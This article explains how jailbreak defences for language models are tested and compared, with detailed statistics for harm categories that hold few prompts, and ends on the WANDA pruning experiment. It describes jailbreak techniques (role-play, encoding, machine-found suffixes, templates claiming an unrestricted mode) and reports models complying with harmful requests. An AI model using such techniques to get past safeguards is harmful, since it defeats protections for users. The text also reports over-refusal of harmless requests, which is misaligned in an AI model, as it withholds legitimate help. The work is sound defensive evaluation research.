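# Comparing jailbreak defences by harm category, and the problem of thinly sampled categories

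## How a jailbreak defence is tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, learn during training to refuse certain requests, such as for help committing a violent crime or exposing a stranger's private details. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would refuse if the user asked plainly. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a story or give the model a role to play. Others encode the request, translate it, break it into harmless-looking pieces, or add a string of odd characters, found by computer search, that makes the model more likely to answer. The original plain request is called the seed prompt.

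A jailbreak defence is a change to a model, or to the software around it, that makes jailbreaks fail more often. Researchers test a defence by running the same attacks on the model with and without it and counting the harmful answers. Much besides the defence affects this count, so the results are hard to interpret without knowing the procedure.

### The main families of defence

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) separates model-level defences, which alter the model itself, from system-level defences, which add checks around an unchanged model.

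Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. Weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that a model's behaviour depends on. Engineers mostly prune to make a model smaller and cheaper. When they prune for safety, they hope that the weights they remove mattered more to harmful answers than to useful ones. Pruning is one of several direct edits to a model's internals, a group that *SoK*, a review of 272 studies by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), treats separately from further training.

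Alignment tuning also changes the weights, but through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model to reproduce the refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs of answers, making the preferred answer (here, a refusal) more probable relative to the rejected one (here, the harmful help).

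Filters sit outside the model. An input filter screens the prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter screens the answer before the user sees it. The crudest filters are lists of forbidden words. Others are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe (Meta's Llama Guard is a common one). A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose text is too improbable to be ordinary language. Some defences alter the prompt instead, by paraphrasing it or attaching a safety instruction.

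The broadest recent comparisons focus mainly on filters and similar defences. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) map six stages at which a defence can act, from training to the final check on the output, but the 15 defences they test are all input filters, changes to the prompt, or output filters. The nine defences that Hong and colleagues test also work from outside a finished model. Neither study measures pruning or alignment tuning as a defence, so evidence on those must come from other sources.

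### Defence by attack by harm

This literature uses two sets of categories that are easy to confuse. A harm category is the kind of harm a prompt asks for, such as discrimination, violence or privacy violation. An attack category is the kind of technique used to get the prompt past the refusal, such as role-play or encoding. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test by an industry and academic consortium, uses eleven harm categories, which it calls hazards, and eight attack categories. It treats the two sets as independent. Role-play can be used in a request for defamatory text as easily as in a request about weapons.

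The type of attack and the category of harm both matter when comparing defences, and a single overall percentage would hide differences in either. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, found that a perplexity filter worked only against GCG, an attack that appends a machine-found string of characters, which is the kind of text such a filter detects. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist GCG and found that it improved against every attack they tried, though less against attacks that did not resemble GCG. They also found that success rates were fairly similar across harm categories on average, but differed substantially between categories for individual models.

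The natural layout for a test is a grid of defence by attack by harm, with a separate count for each cell. Suppose a team compares three versions of a model (untouched, pruned and tuned) under six attacks and across ten harm categories. That makes 180 cells, and with 100 seed prompts spread evenly over the ten categories, each cell rests on ten responses. Real projects often collect more responses, but they do so by reusing the same requests. Hong and colleagues ran 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence and got 166,200 responses, all from the same 100 requests. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applies six attacks to 520 requests to produce 3,120 test prompts.

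### One seed prompt from start to finish

A seed prompt on privacy, such as a request for a private person's home address, goes through five steps in Maple and colleagues' procedure.

1. The testers send the seed prompt as it stands and keep the answer as a baseline. Most models will refuse.
2. A program rewrites the seed prompt, here by setting it inside a role-play. The aim of the request stays the same.
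3. The testers send the rewritten prompt to the same model, with the same settings and no earlier conversation, and record one answer.
4. A judge decides whether the answer counts as harmful. The judge in such tests can be a person, a word list or another model; MLCommons combines several models. They check for a refusal, decode the answer if it is in code, and then score from 0 to 2 how far it would help someone do the harm. General background scores 1. Disclosing the address, or giving usable steps towards it, scores 2, and only a 2 is a violation. (For most other harms, an answer that treats the harm as acceptable can be a violation as well.)
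5. A violation adds one to the tally for that cell of the grid: this version of the model, role-play, privacy.

Once every seed prompt in the category has gone through, the tally becomes an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that drew a harmful response according to the judge:

ASR = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

Here N is the number of responses the model gives under attack, and each c is 1 if the judge calls that response harmful and 0 if not. If 6 of 24 privacy prompts succeed, the ASR for the cell is 25%. The same attack can have quite different ASRs because judges make mistakes and because some studies allow several tries at each request and count the request as a success if any try works.

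The baseline matters because models sometimes comply with undisguised harmful requests. Maple and colleagues put their 24 privacy prompts to eight models without any attack, and 17.71% of the answers (34 of 192) were violations. Attacks raised the rate only to 20.60%. For violent crimes, they raised it from 1.56% to 16.67%. The attacks therefore weakened refusals far more for violent crimes, even though privacy had the higher ASR. MLCommons reports this effect as the Resilience Gap, the rate of safe responses without attack minus the rate under attack. The gap was 2.89 percentage points for privacy and 15.11 for violent crimes.

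To compare defences, researchers repeat the steps on each version of the model. They can either replay attack prompts that an earlier search produced against the undefended model or run the search again on the defended one. Chao and colleagues replayed prompts, and they note that this gives only a lower bound on the worst case. A prompt fitted closely to one set of weights may well stop working when the weights change for any reason, so replayed attacks could make both pruning and tuning look more effective than they are.

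### Why the test set has to be shared

ASRs from different papers are rarely comparable. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work, and showed that changing only the permitted answer length could shift the ASR by up to 30% when the judge was a list of phrases. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because studies define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others require the model to deliver the harmful content. The seed prompts also affect the ASR. Chao and colleagues got somewhat lower rates for GCG than earlier papers had, which they attributed mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge. If one team tests pruning on its own requests and another tests DPO on different ones, nobody can tell whether the requests account for the whole difference between their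 ASRs.

Two benchmarks from 2024 were built to fix this. HarmBench supplies 510 harmful requests in seven harm categories, a purpose-built judge and a fixed answer length of 512 tokens (word fragments). Its first release included results for 18 attacks against 33 models. JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 requests in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies, and it adds an archive of attack prompts and a harmless counterpart for each harmful request. The two benchmarks overlap, since 27 of JailbreakBench's requests come from HarmBench or from a competition set that HarmBench absorbed. Another 18 come from AdvBench, an older set. JailbreakBench limits answers to 150 tokens by default, far fewer than HarmBench, so scores on the two standard benchmarks should not be compared directly.

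Both are still in use in 2026, though studies often use only parts of them. Luo and Han take their requests from JailbreakBench and their judge from HarmBench. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a study of a new defence, gets most of its harmful requests from JailbreakBench, while the few-shot study with the 3,120 prompts uses HarmBench, AdvBench and the larger SG-Bench. Hong and colleagues drew their 100 requests from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AIR-Bench. JailbreakBench requests are also used to test the judges themselves, as in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026). MLCommons takes its seed prompts from AILuminate, its own general safety benchmark, and keeps the attack prompts secret because developers can train a model against public prompts and raise its score without making it more robust. This is a real concern with test sets that have been public since 2024 or earlier.

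### What has to stand beside the attack success rate

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. Maple and colleagues call such a system "vacuously safe". Testers therefore also measure over-refusal and general ability.

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Testers measure it with requests that are close to a dangerous subject but ask for nothing harmful. JailbreakBench includes harmless requests matched to its harmful ones, while XSTest and OR-Bench are separate sets for testing over-refusal. Chao and colleagues found that Llama-2, an older open model from Meta, refused more than 60% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna, another open model. Llama-2 also had an ASR of only 3% under GCG. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harmless requests are borderline, but part of Llama-2's apparent strength is probably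 a tendency to refuse anything near a sensitive topic.

A defence can also make a model's answers worse even when the model doesn't refuse. Hong and colleagues applied five defences to six models and gave them ordinary multiple-choice questions, on which the undefended models scored 89.2%.

| Defence | ASR without and with the defence | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
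| Output filter | 26.5% → 2.7% | −60.6 | +68.0 |
| Back-translation (reconstructs the prompt) | 26.5% → 4.6% | −78.5 | +5.3 |
| Input filter | 26.6% → 9.9% | −69.0 | +15.0 |
| JailGuard (compares answers to altered prompts) | 26.6% → 16.5% | −18.2 | +20.0 |
| SmoothLLM (makes random changes to the prompt) | 26.5% → 22.8% | −2.8 | 0.0 |

The output filter has by far the lowest ASR, but it leaves the models answering fewer than a third of the questions correctly. Back-translation reduces accuracy even further while adding hardly any refusals, so counting refusals would have missed most of the damage. Both filters in the table are deliberately simple, built on lists of phrases, so their results don't show how well filters work in general. The trade-off is also not always this severe. On five open models, PrimeGuard, a defence that routes each prompt according to its apparent intent and risk,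 cut the ASR from 37.9% to 6.9% and lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 4.0 points, though scores on tests of following written instructions fell by 10 to 12 points.

A model can appear safe because it lacks the ability to understand an attack. The small open model Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests in the same study but to only 24.8% on average after attacks rewrote them, although the attacks had not made it more careful. In matched cases, Hong and colleagues found models that answered the direct request but could not understand it in code, in reversed text or as a picture made of characters. Pruning could also make a model look safer this way, since a model that understands text less well will fail to follow more of the encoded requests even if it is no more inclined to refuse.

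## What a small number of prompts can show

Suppose a pruned model gives harmful answers to 6 of 24 privacy prompts under attack, and a tuned model to 3 of 24. Their ASRs are 25% and 12.5%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Two models with the same underlying rate, about 19%, would differ by three or more successes in roughly a third of such tests. Statisticians have had ways of handling this for decades. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, evaluators of language models have mostly ignored these methods, treating the score as an exact measurement and reporting it without an error bar.

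### What an ASR estimates

An ASR of 25% on 24 privacy prompts describes how the model did on those prompts. Most readers want to know how it would do on privacy requests in general, including ones nobody has written yet, and the ASR is only an estimate of that. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) formalises this by treating the questions in a test as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of similar questions, so the true rate is the ASR over that whole population.

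Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to jailbreaks in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, using an analogy with clinical trials. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one, those figures accurately describe the patients in the trial. The claim that the new treatment is better also covers patients outside the trial, so it needs at least a significance test. The claim "this defence halves privacy jailbreaks" needs one too, because it covers prompts that were not tested.

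JailbreakBench is a fixed list of 100 requests. If a model always answers a given prompt in the same way, running the list gives its score exactly. One might therefore object that the score has no sampling error and that an interval around it is meaningless.

The objection is correct about the score on the list. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the listed questions) from "generalized accuracy" (performance across the wider universe of similar questions) in *New Report*, its announcement of the technical report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Each needs its own interval. The usual calculation divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. It is valid for generalized accuracy, at least with enough questions, but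 gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy because it includes uncertainty from choosing questions that are already fixed. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the list without differing significantly on the wider universe. A team can leave out the uncertainty from choosing prompts if it claims only that one defence beat another on these 24 prompts, but needs to include it when drawing a conclusion about privacy.

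A more serious version of the objection is that the prompts are not a random sample. A few people wrote them and may have missed whole kinds of privacy request. This is true, and it makes the real uncertainty larger than the calculated interval, so the intervals below are best read as minimums. They also leave out errors by the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that intervals account only for sampling variation. Adding prompts would not fix an unfair comparison, just as enrolling more patients would not make it fair to compare three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another.

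### Intervals for a single rate

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true rate 95% of the time. The textbook version relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of large samples follow a bell curve:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

Here p is the observed ASR and N the number of prompts. For 6 successes in 24 prompts, the square root (the standard error) is 8.8 percentage points and the interval runs from 7.7% to 42.3%.

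The formula fails for the low counts of successful attacks that good defences produce. If none of 24 attacks succeeds, p and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails. With one, two or three successes in 24, the lower end of the interval falls below zero.

The textbook 95% interval is also too narrow in less extreme cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test sets with known true rates and 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the textbook intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

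The Wilson interval fixes most of this. It contains every true rate θ for which the observed rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from θ instead of from p. Solving for θ gives:

[p + z²/2N ± z × √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96

For 6 of 24, this works out as (0.330 ± 0.191) / 1.160, or 12.0% to 44.9%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is based on the binomial distribution, the exact distribution of successes in a fixed number of independent tries. Its upper limit is the true rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of successes or fewer, and its lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. For 6 of 24, the interval runs from 9.8% to 46.7%. Whatever the true rate is, the Clopper-Pearson method captures it at least 95% of the time, but its intervals are usually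 wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all true rates as equally likely.

When no attack succeeds, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit has a simple formula. If the true rate is θ, the chance that all N attacks fail is (1 − θ)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.025 and solving for θ gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/N).

| Prompts | Upper limit after no successes (Clopper-Pearson) | Upper limit after no successes (Wilson) | Wilson interval when about a fifth succeed |
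|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.8% | 27.8% | 5.7% to 51.0% (2 of 10) |
| 24 | 14.2% | 13.8% | 9.2% to 40.5% (5 of 24) |
| 45 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 10.9% to 33.8% (9 of 45) |
| 100 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 13.3% to 28.9% (20 of 100) |

Ten refusals out of ten are therefore compatible with a model that fails almost one time in three. The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of prompts, and getting it below 1% takes 368 prompts without a single success. (Some papers quote a one-sided limit of about 3/N, which is lower because it puts the whole 5% allowance for error on one side. Two-sided and one-sided limits should not appear in the same comparison.)

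Real tests often find no successful jailbreaks. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran 100 publicly circulating jailbreak prompts against six open models, with and without defences that work from outside the model. Four models refused all 100 prompts even without these defences. Each of those results is still consistent with a true jailbreak success rate of up to 3.6%. That is high for the most dangerous requests, because an attacker can keep trying new prompts.

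### How many prompts a comparison needs

Comparing two defences is harder than measuring one, because both rates are uncertain. If the two defences are tested on different prompts, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The pruned model had 6 successes in 24 and the tuned model had 3, a difference of 12.5 points with a standard error of about 11 points. A textbook interval runs from roughly 9 points in favour of the pruned model to 34 points in favour of the tuned one.

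Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. Miller gives a general formula for the number of questions, which for yes-or-no outcomes on separate sets of prompts becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 20% to 10%, n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or about 200 prompts for each defence.

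| True ASR under the two defences | Prompts for each defence |
|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 55 |
| 20% and 5% | 73 |
| 20% and 10% | 197 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 |
| 20% and 15% | 903 |

The number of prompts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference in success rates, so detecting a small improvement takes many prompts. With 24 prompts per defence, even a defence that stops every attack can go undetected. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, finds a significant difference from zero successes only if at least five of the 24 attacks without the defence succeed. If the true success rate without the defence is 20%, that happens 54% of the time, so the test would miss the defence's effect the other 46% of the time.

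A finding of "no significant difference" in a thin category is therefore very weak evidence that two defences are equally good. Pratap and colleagues found that SmoothLLM, which randomly changes the prompt, lowered the ASR of IBM's Granite 4.1 from 56% to 49%. They correctly report that this fall is not significant (p ≈ 0.32, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time). But they had 100 prompts per condition, and detecting a true fall of seven points would have taken around 800. We therefore can't tell from their result whether SmoothLLM helps Granite a little or not at all.

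In Miller's worked example, 969 questions are needed to detect a difference of 3 points, so he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. The example already assumes a paired comparison, which needs fewer questions than the formula above. It also concerns whole benchmarks, whereas a single harm category in JailbreakBench has only ten requests on average.

### Giving both defences the same prompts

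The figure of 200 prompts assumes that each defence faces different prompts. Most jailbreak studies give every defence the same ones, which makes the comparison much more efficient. Some prompts defeat almost any defence and others defeat none, and comparing results prompt by prompt removes that variation. Miller shows that this pairing reduces the variance of the difference between two models' mean scores by twice the covariance of their scores, divided by the number of questions. In his worked example, a correlation of 0.5 between the scores cuts the variance by a third without extra questions.

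For yes-or-no outcomes, the standard paired method is McNemar's test. Take 45 privacy prompts, all put to both a pruned and a tuned model:

| | Tuned model: harmful answer | Tuned model: safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Pruned model: harmful answer** | 4 | 8 |
| **Pruned model: safe answer** | 1 | 32 |

The ASRs are 12 of 45 (26.7%) and 5 of 45 (11.1%). The gap is (8 − 1) / 45, because eight prompts defeat only the first model and one defeats only the second. Only these nine prompts give information about which model is safer, because the other 36 defeat both or neither.

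If the two models were equally safe, each of those nine prompts would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of nine tosses splitting 8 to 1 or more unevenly is 20/512, or 3.9%, so the difference is significant at the 5% level. An ordinary unpaired test on the same totals gives 5.9%. (With larger counts, researchers often use an approximation: for b prompts that defeat only the first model and c that defeat only the second, they calculate (b − c)² / (b + c) and call the difference significant if it exceeds 3.84.)

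Pairing doesn't always make a result significant, because a given gap in ASR is weaker evidence when the two defences fail on different prompts more often. If the models had differed on 13 prompts, splitting 10 to 3, their ASRs would not have changed, but the p-value would have been 9.2%.

Pairing can also save a lot of prompts. If d is the share of prompts on which the defences differ and δ the difference in ASR, the sample size for 80% power is approximately:

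n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

A fall from 20% to 10% is easiest to detect when the new defence stops half of the successful attacks and lets no new ones through. Then d, the share of prompts on which the two defences give different results, is 10%, and about 71 prompts are enough. If the new defence stops attacks that succeeded on 12% of prompts but lets through new ones on 2%, about 102 are enough. If successes under one defence are unrelated to successes under the other, d is 26% and the figure returns to 197. Exact tests require somewhat more prompts than these approximations. All of these figures assume that both defences face the same prompts.

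If two defences give different results on five prompts, and the same defence does better on all five, the p-value is 6.3%. With six such prompts it is 3.1%. Two defences therefore cannot differ significantly at the 5% level in a category unless their results differ on at least six prompts, which is more than half of a ten-prompt category. Adding prompts that every version of the model refuses makes the category look better covered but does not change the p-value.

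Published totals often leave out the information that a paired test needs. Pratap and colleagues put the same 100 prompts to Granite with and without SmoothLLM, but used an unpaired test. Attack success fell from 56% without SmoothLLM to 49% with it. That fall could mean that SmoothLLM stopped seven attacks and let no new ones through, in which case a paired test would give p = 0.016. It could also mean that SmoothLLM stopped 51 and let through 44 new ones, in which case p would be above 0.5. When the baseline is zero, readers can work out the paired result themselves, because changes can only go in one direction. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 prompts without a defence, but complied with four under SmoothLLM (p = 0.125) and with 11 under Erase-and-Check (p = 0.001), a defence that deletes parts of the prompt and screens what remains. This is good evidence that something in the Erase-and-Check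 set-up made the model less safe, but there is little evidence of the same for SmoothLLM.

Some prompts give different results only because a model's answers vary randomly, since the same version can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by also comparing two samples from the same model, where there is no true effect. It cites Wang (2025), who distinguishes the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise in the answers, and who found paired analysis up to several times more powerful than unpaired.

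### Testing many categories at once

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. Suppose two defences are equally good in each of 20 harm categories, and a team tests every category at the 5% level. The team should expect one false finding (20 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The grid described earlier has three model versions, six attacks and ten categories. Comparing the pruned and tuned versions with the untouched one for every combination of attack and category takes 120 tests, with six expected false findings. If the report then highlights only the striking cells, readers can't tell which are false.

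The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 categories, a category needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The chance of any false finding is then at most 5%, however the tests are related. The correction also reduces power, so with unpaired prompts, detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes about 374 prompts per defence instead of 197. A paired test needs at least ten prompts on which the defences differ, even if all ten favour the same defence, so a category with ten prompts could pass only if one defence failed on every prompt and the other on none.

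The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all the findings a team reports. The team sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k / m. It then finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and reports that category and all those ranked above it. Here are the six smallest of 20 invented p-values, with the other 14 all above 0.10:

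| Rank | p-value | Uncorrected (0.05) | Bonferroni (0.0025) | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | significant | significant | 0.0025: significant |
| 2 | 0.004 | significant | no | 0.0050: significant |
| 3 | 0.006 | significant | no | 0.0075: significant |
| 4 | 0.012 | significant | no | 0.0100: no |
| 5 | 0.030 | significant | no | 0.0125: no |
| 6 | 0.041 | significant | no | 0.0150: no |

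The team would report six categories without a correction, three with Benjamini-Hochberg and one with Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first search for categories that deserve more prompts, and its guarantee holds when the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. Bonferroni makes more sense when somebody will act on a single finding, such as a claim that pruning makes a model more willing to help with violence. Neither correction adds information to a category with few prompts. Partial pooling can do so, under further assumptions, by drawing each category's estimate towards the average of the others.

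Pratap and colleagues say that they do not correct for multiple comparisons across the 30 combinations of model and defence in their main results. The largest increase they found was for Microsoft's Phi-4, whose ASR rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. An unpaired test on those totals gives a p-value of about 0.03, but a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests would require a p-value below 0.0017. The increase may well be real, and a paired test might show it, but the totals alone don't establish it. Granite's fall from 56% to 28% under Self-Denoised Smoothing, which masks parts of a prompt and has the model fill them in, meets the corrected threshold, with a p-value below 0.0001.

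### When responses are not independent

The calculations so far assume that each prompt provides independent evidence. Jailbreak tests routinely violate this assumption. A team with 45 privacy requests might put each one into ten role-play templates and collect 450 responses. But if the model refuses a request in one template, it is likely to refuse it in the others too, so the tenth response to that request adds much less information than the first.

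Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses in each group, or cluster, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if responses in a cluster are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would carry the same information. If 45 requests are each put into ten templates, there are 450 responses and m is 10. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 82. If ρ is 1, it is only 45. At an ASR of 20%, the naive interval would be about 3.7 percentage points either way, and a design effect of 5.5 widens that to about 8.7.

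The responses also share templates, and a weak template lowers the success rate of all 45 requests that use it. To draw conclusions about role-play in general, and not just its own ten templates, the team has to account for this clustering too. With a correlation of 0.5 within requests and 0.1 within templates, the design effect becomes 1 + 9 × 0.5 + 44 × 0.1 = 9.9, and the effective sample falls to about 45. The template correlation is small, but it adds 4.4 to the design effect because each template has 45 responses.

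Clustering is especially easy to misjudge when no attack succeeds, because every response is the same and the data contain no variation from which to estimate ρ. Treating 450 refusals as independent gives an upper limit of 0.8% on the success rate. The cautious choice is to count the 45 requests instead, which raises the limit to 7.9%.

ρ can vary between benchmarks. On MGSM, which asks 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages each, Miller found that allowing for clustering made the standard error 1.88 times as large. This implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 answers gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled.

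*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect by drawing repeated samples of 100 mathematics problems and changing only the number of templates they came from. A small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation across samples of 2.7 points with 100 templates, 6.6 points with 20, and 9.2 points with ten. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about the same width, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. For these problems, ρ was about 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the median estimate of ρ was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects were only as informative as about 26 chosen at random.

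Qiu also tested whether the design effect could predict the loss in advance. On the mathematics problems, the simple formula underestimated the increase in the standard deviation by 13 to 21%, because the samples with one problem per template used up much of a limited pool and so varied unusually little. Correcting for the size of the pool brought the prediction for ten templates to 3.49 times the baseline, close to the measured 3.52. Qiu advises estimating ρ from a pilot run or earlier results, because a test set with only a handful of clusters has too little information to estimate it well. Bowyer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from simulations with few questions, in which even the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave the right coverage.

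Some published intervals on jailbreaks look too narrow because they treat repeated tests of the same prompts as independent. Pratap and colleagues report that Erase-and-Check missed 91 of 283 cases, or 32%, with a Wilson interval of 27.0% to 37.8%. Those cases come from applying three settings of the defence to the same prompts and models, and the average attack success rate was identical at all three settings. If each case is in effect counted three times, only about 94 are independent, and the interval should run from about 24% to 42%.

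Reusing requests also adds only a limited amount of information. As the number of responses per request, m, grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of requests divided by ρ, the correlation between responses to the same request. If that correlation were only 0.2 across all of Hong and colleagues' models, attacks and defences, the average of their 166,200 responses to 100 requests would be about as precise as an average of 500 independent responses. Repeating an identical prompt has a similar limit. In an example of Miller's where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third and four answers cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

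The easiest safe way to analyse such data is to treat each request as one unit. For each of the 45 requests, the team calculates the share of templates that succeeded under each defence and takes the difference. It can then resample whole requests, each with its paired difference, to get an interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which compares a model against itself, likewise resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

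### Published guidance

Miller's 2024 recommendations are still the usual starting point. He advises evaluators to report the number of questions and the standard error next to every score, along with the number of clusters if questions come in groups. He also advises them to compare models question by question, and to calculate before a test whether it can detect the difference they care about. Bowyer and colleagues agree that scores need error bars but reject using the central limit theorem to calculate them for small tests. The disagreement matters little for a benchmark with thousands of questions. For harm categories with 10 to 50 prompts, Bowyer and colleagues have the better case, since their alternatives do much better in small samples and no worse in large ones. They decline to name a sample size above which the central limit theorem becomes safe to use, because the threshold depends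 on the data.

*A Calibrated Instrument* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Correct standard errors would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large, so a difference that looked clearly significant could easily turn out not to be.

Government bodies began to publish advice in 2026. NIST's draft guide to testing language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, issued its own guide. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) says that the number of test items affects statistical power, which evaluators can check with a power analysis. It also recommends diverse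 items, so that quirks shared by many of them do not distort the result. It sets no minimum number of items, and it explicitly excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming, which include jailbreak comparisons.

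## Experiments on pruning

The claim that pruning protects against jailbreaks goes back to one paper, *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024). It reported that removing up to 20% of the weights in a language model's attention layers, without retraining, led the model to refuse more jailbreak prompts. Later studies of pruning for compression (making a model smaller) mostly found no such benefit, and several found weaker refusals or more bias.

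### How WANDA chooses weights

Hasan and colleagues used WANDA, which Sun and colleagues had introduced in 2023 as a compression method. A language model consists largely of linear layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. WANDA gives every weight a score:

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖₂

W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖₂ measures how large input j tends to be when the model runs on some sample text (the calibration data). It is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over all tokens in that text.

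An older method, magnitude pruning, looks only at the size of the weight. The two can disagree, as in this invented example of four weights that feed the same output:

| Weight | Size of its input | WANDA score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 3.0 |

Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning removes the weights 0.3 and 0.1. WANDA removes 0.3 and 0.9, and keeps 0.1 because its input is large. WANDA compares weights only with others that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its weights. It does not change the weights it keeps. *UniComp* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) timed WANDA at 41 seconds on a model with 8 billion weights.

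Setting scattered weights to zero does little to improve efficiency, because ordinary file formats store a zero like any other number. Von Rad and colleagues found that removing half the weights this way left the model's size unchanged and raised its speed by 2%. A stricter pattern called 2:4, which zeroes two weights in every block of four, raised the speed by 72% on suitable hardware but damaged the model more. A safety gain would therefore be the main practical reason to prune 20% of the attention weights with plain WANDA.

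### The experiment behind the claim

Hasan and colleagues wrote 225 harmful requests, 45 in each of five categories: misinformation, cybercrime and security threats, hate speech and discrimination, substance abuse and dangerous practices, and other unlawful behaviour. Each category mixes requests of low, medium and high severity. They put each request into all ten jailbreak templates, making 2,250 prompts. Four templates use role-play, three disguise the request as part of another task, and three tell the model it is running in a mode without restrictions.

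They tested three models with 7 billion weights each: Llama-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. Only Llama-2 Chat had gone through RLHF. They pruned the attention layers, which carry information between different parts of the text, to 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge on 150 responses that they had labelled by hand as refused, incomplete or correct. Both incomplete and correct answers counted as successful jailbreaks. That is a good choice for a pruning study, because a model doesn't score as safer just because pruning has left it too damaged to give a useful answer. The judge agreed with the human labels on all 59 validation responses, but by the Clopper-Pearson method this is still compatible with an error rate of up to 6%. Errors at that rate could matter for a modest effect if they were unevenly split between pruned and unpruned models.

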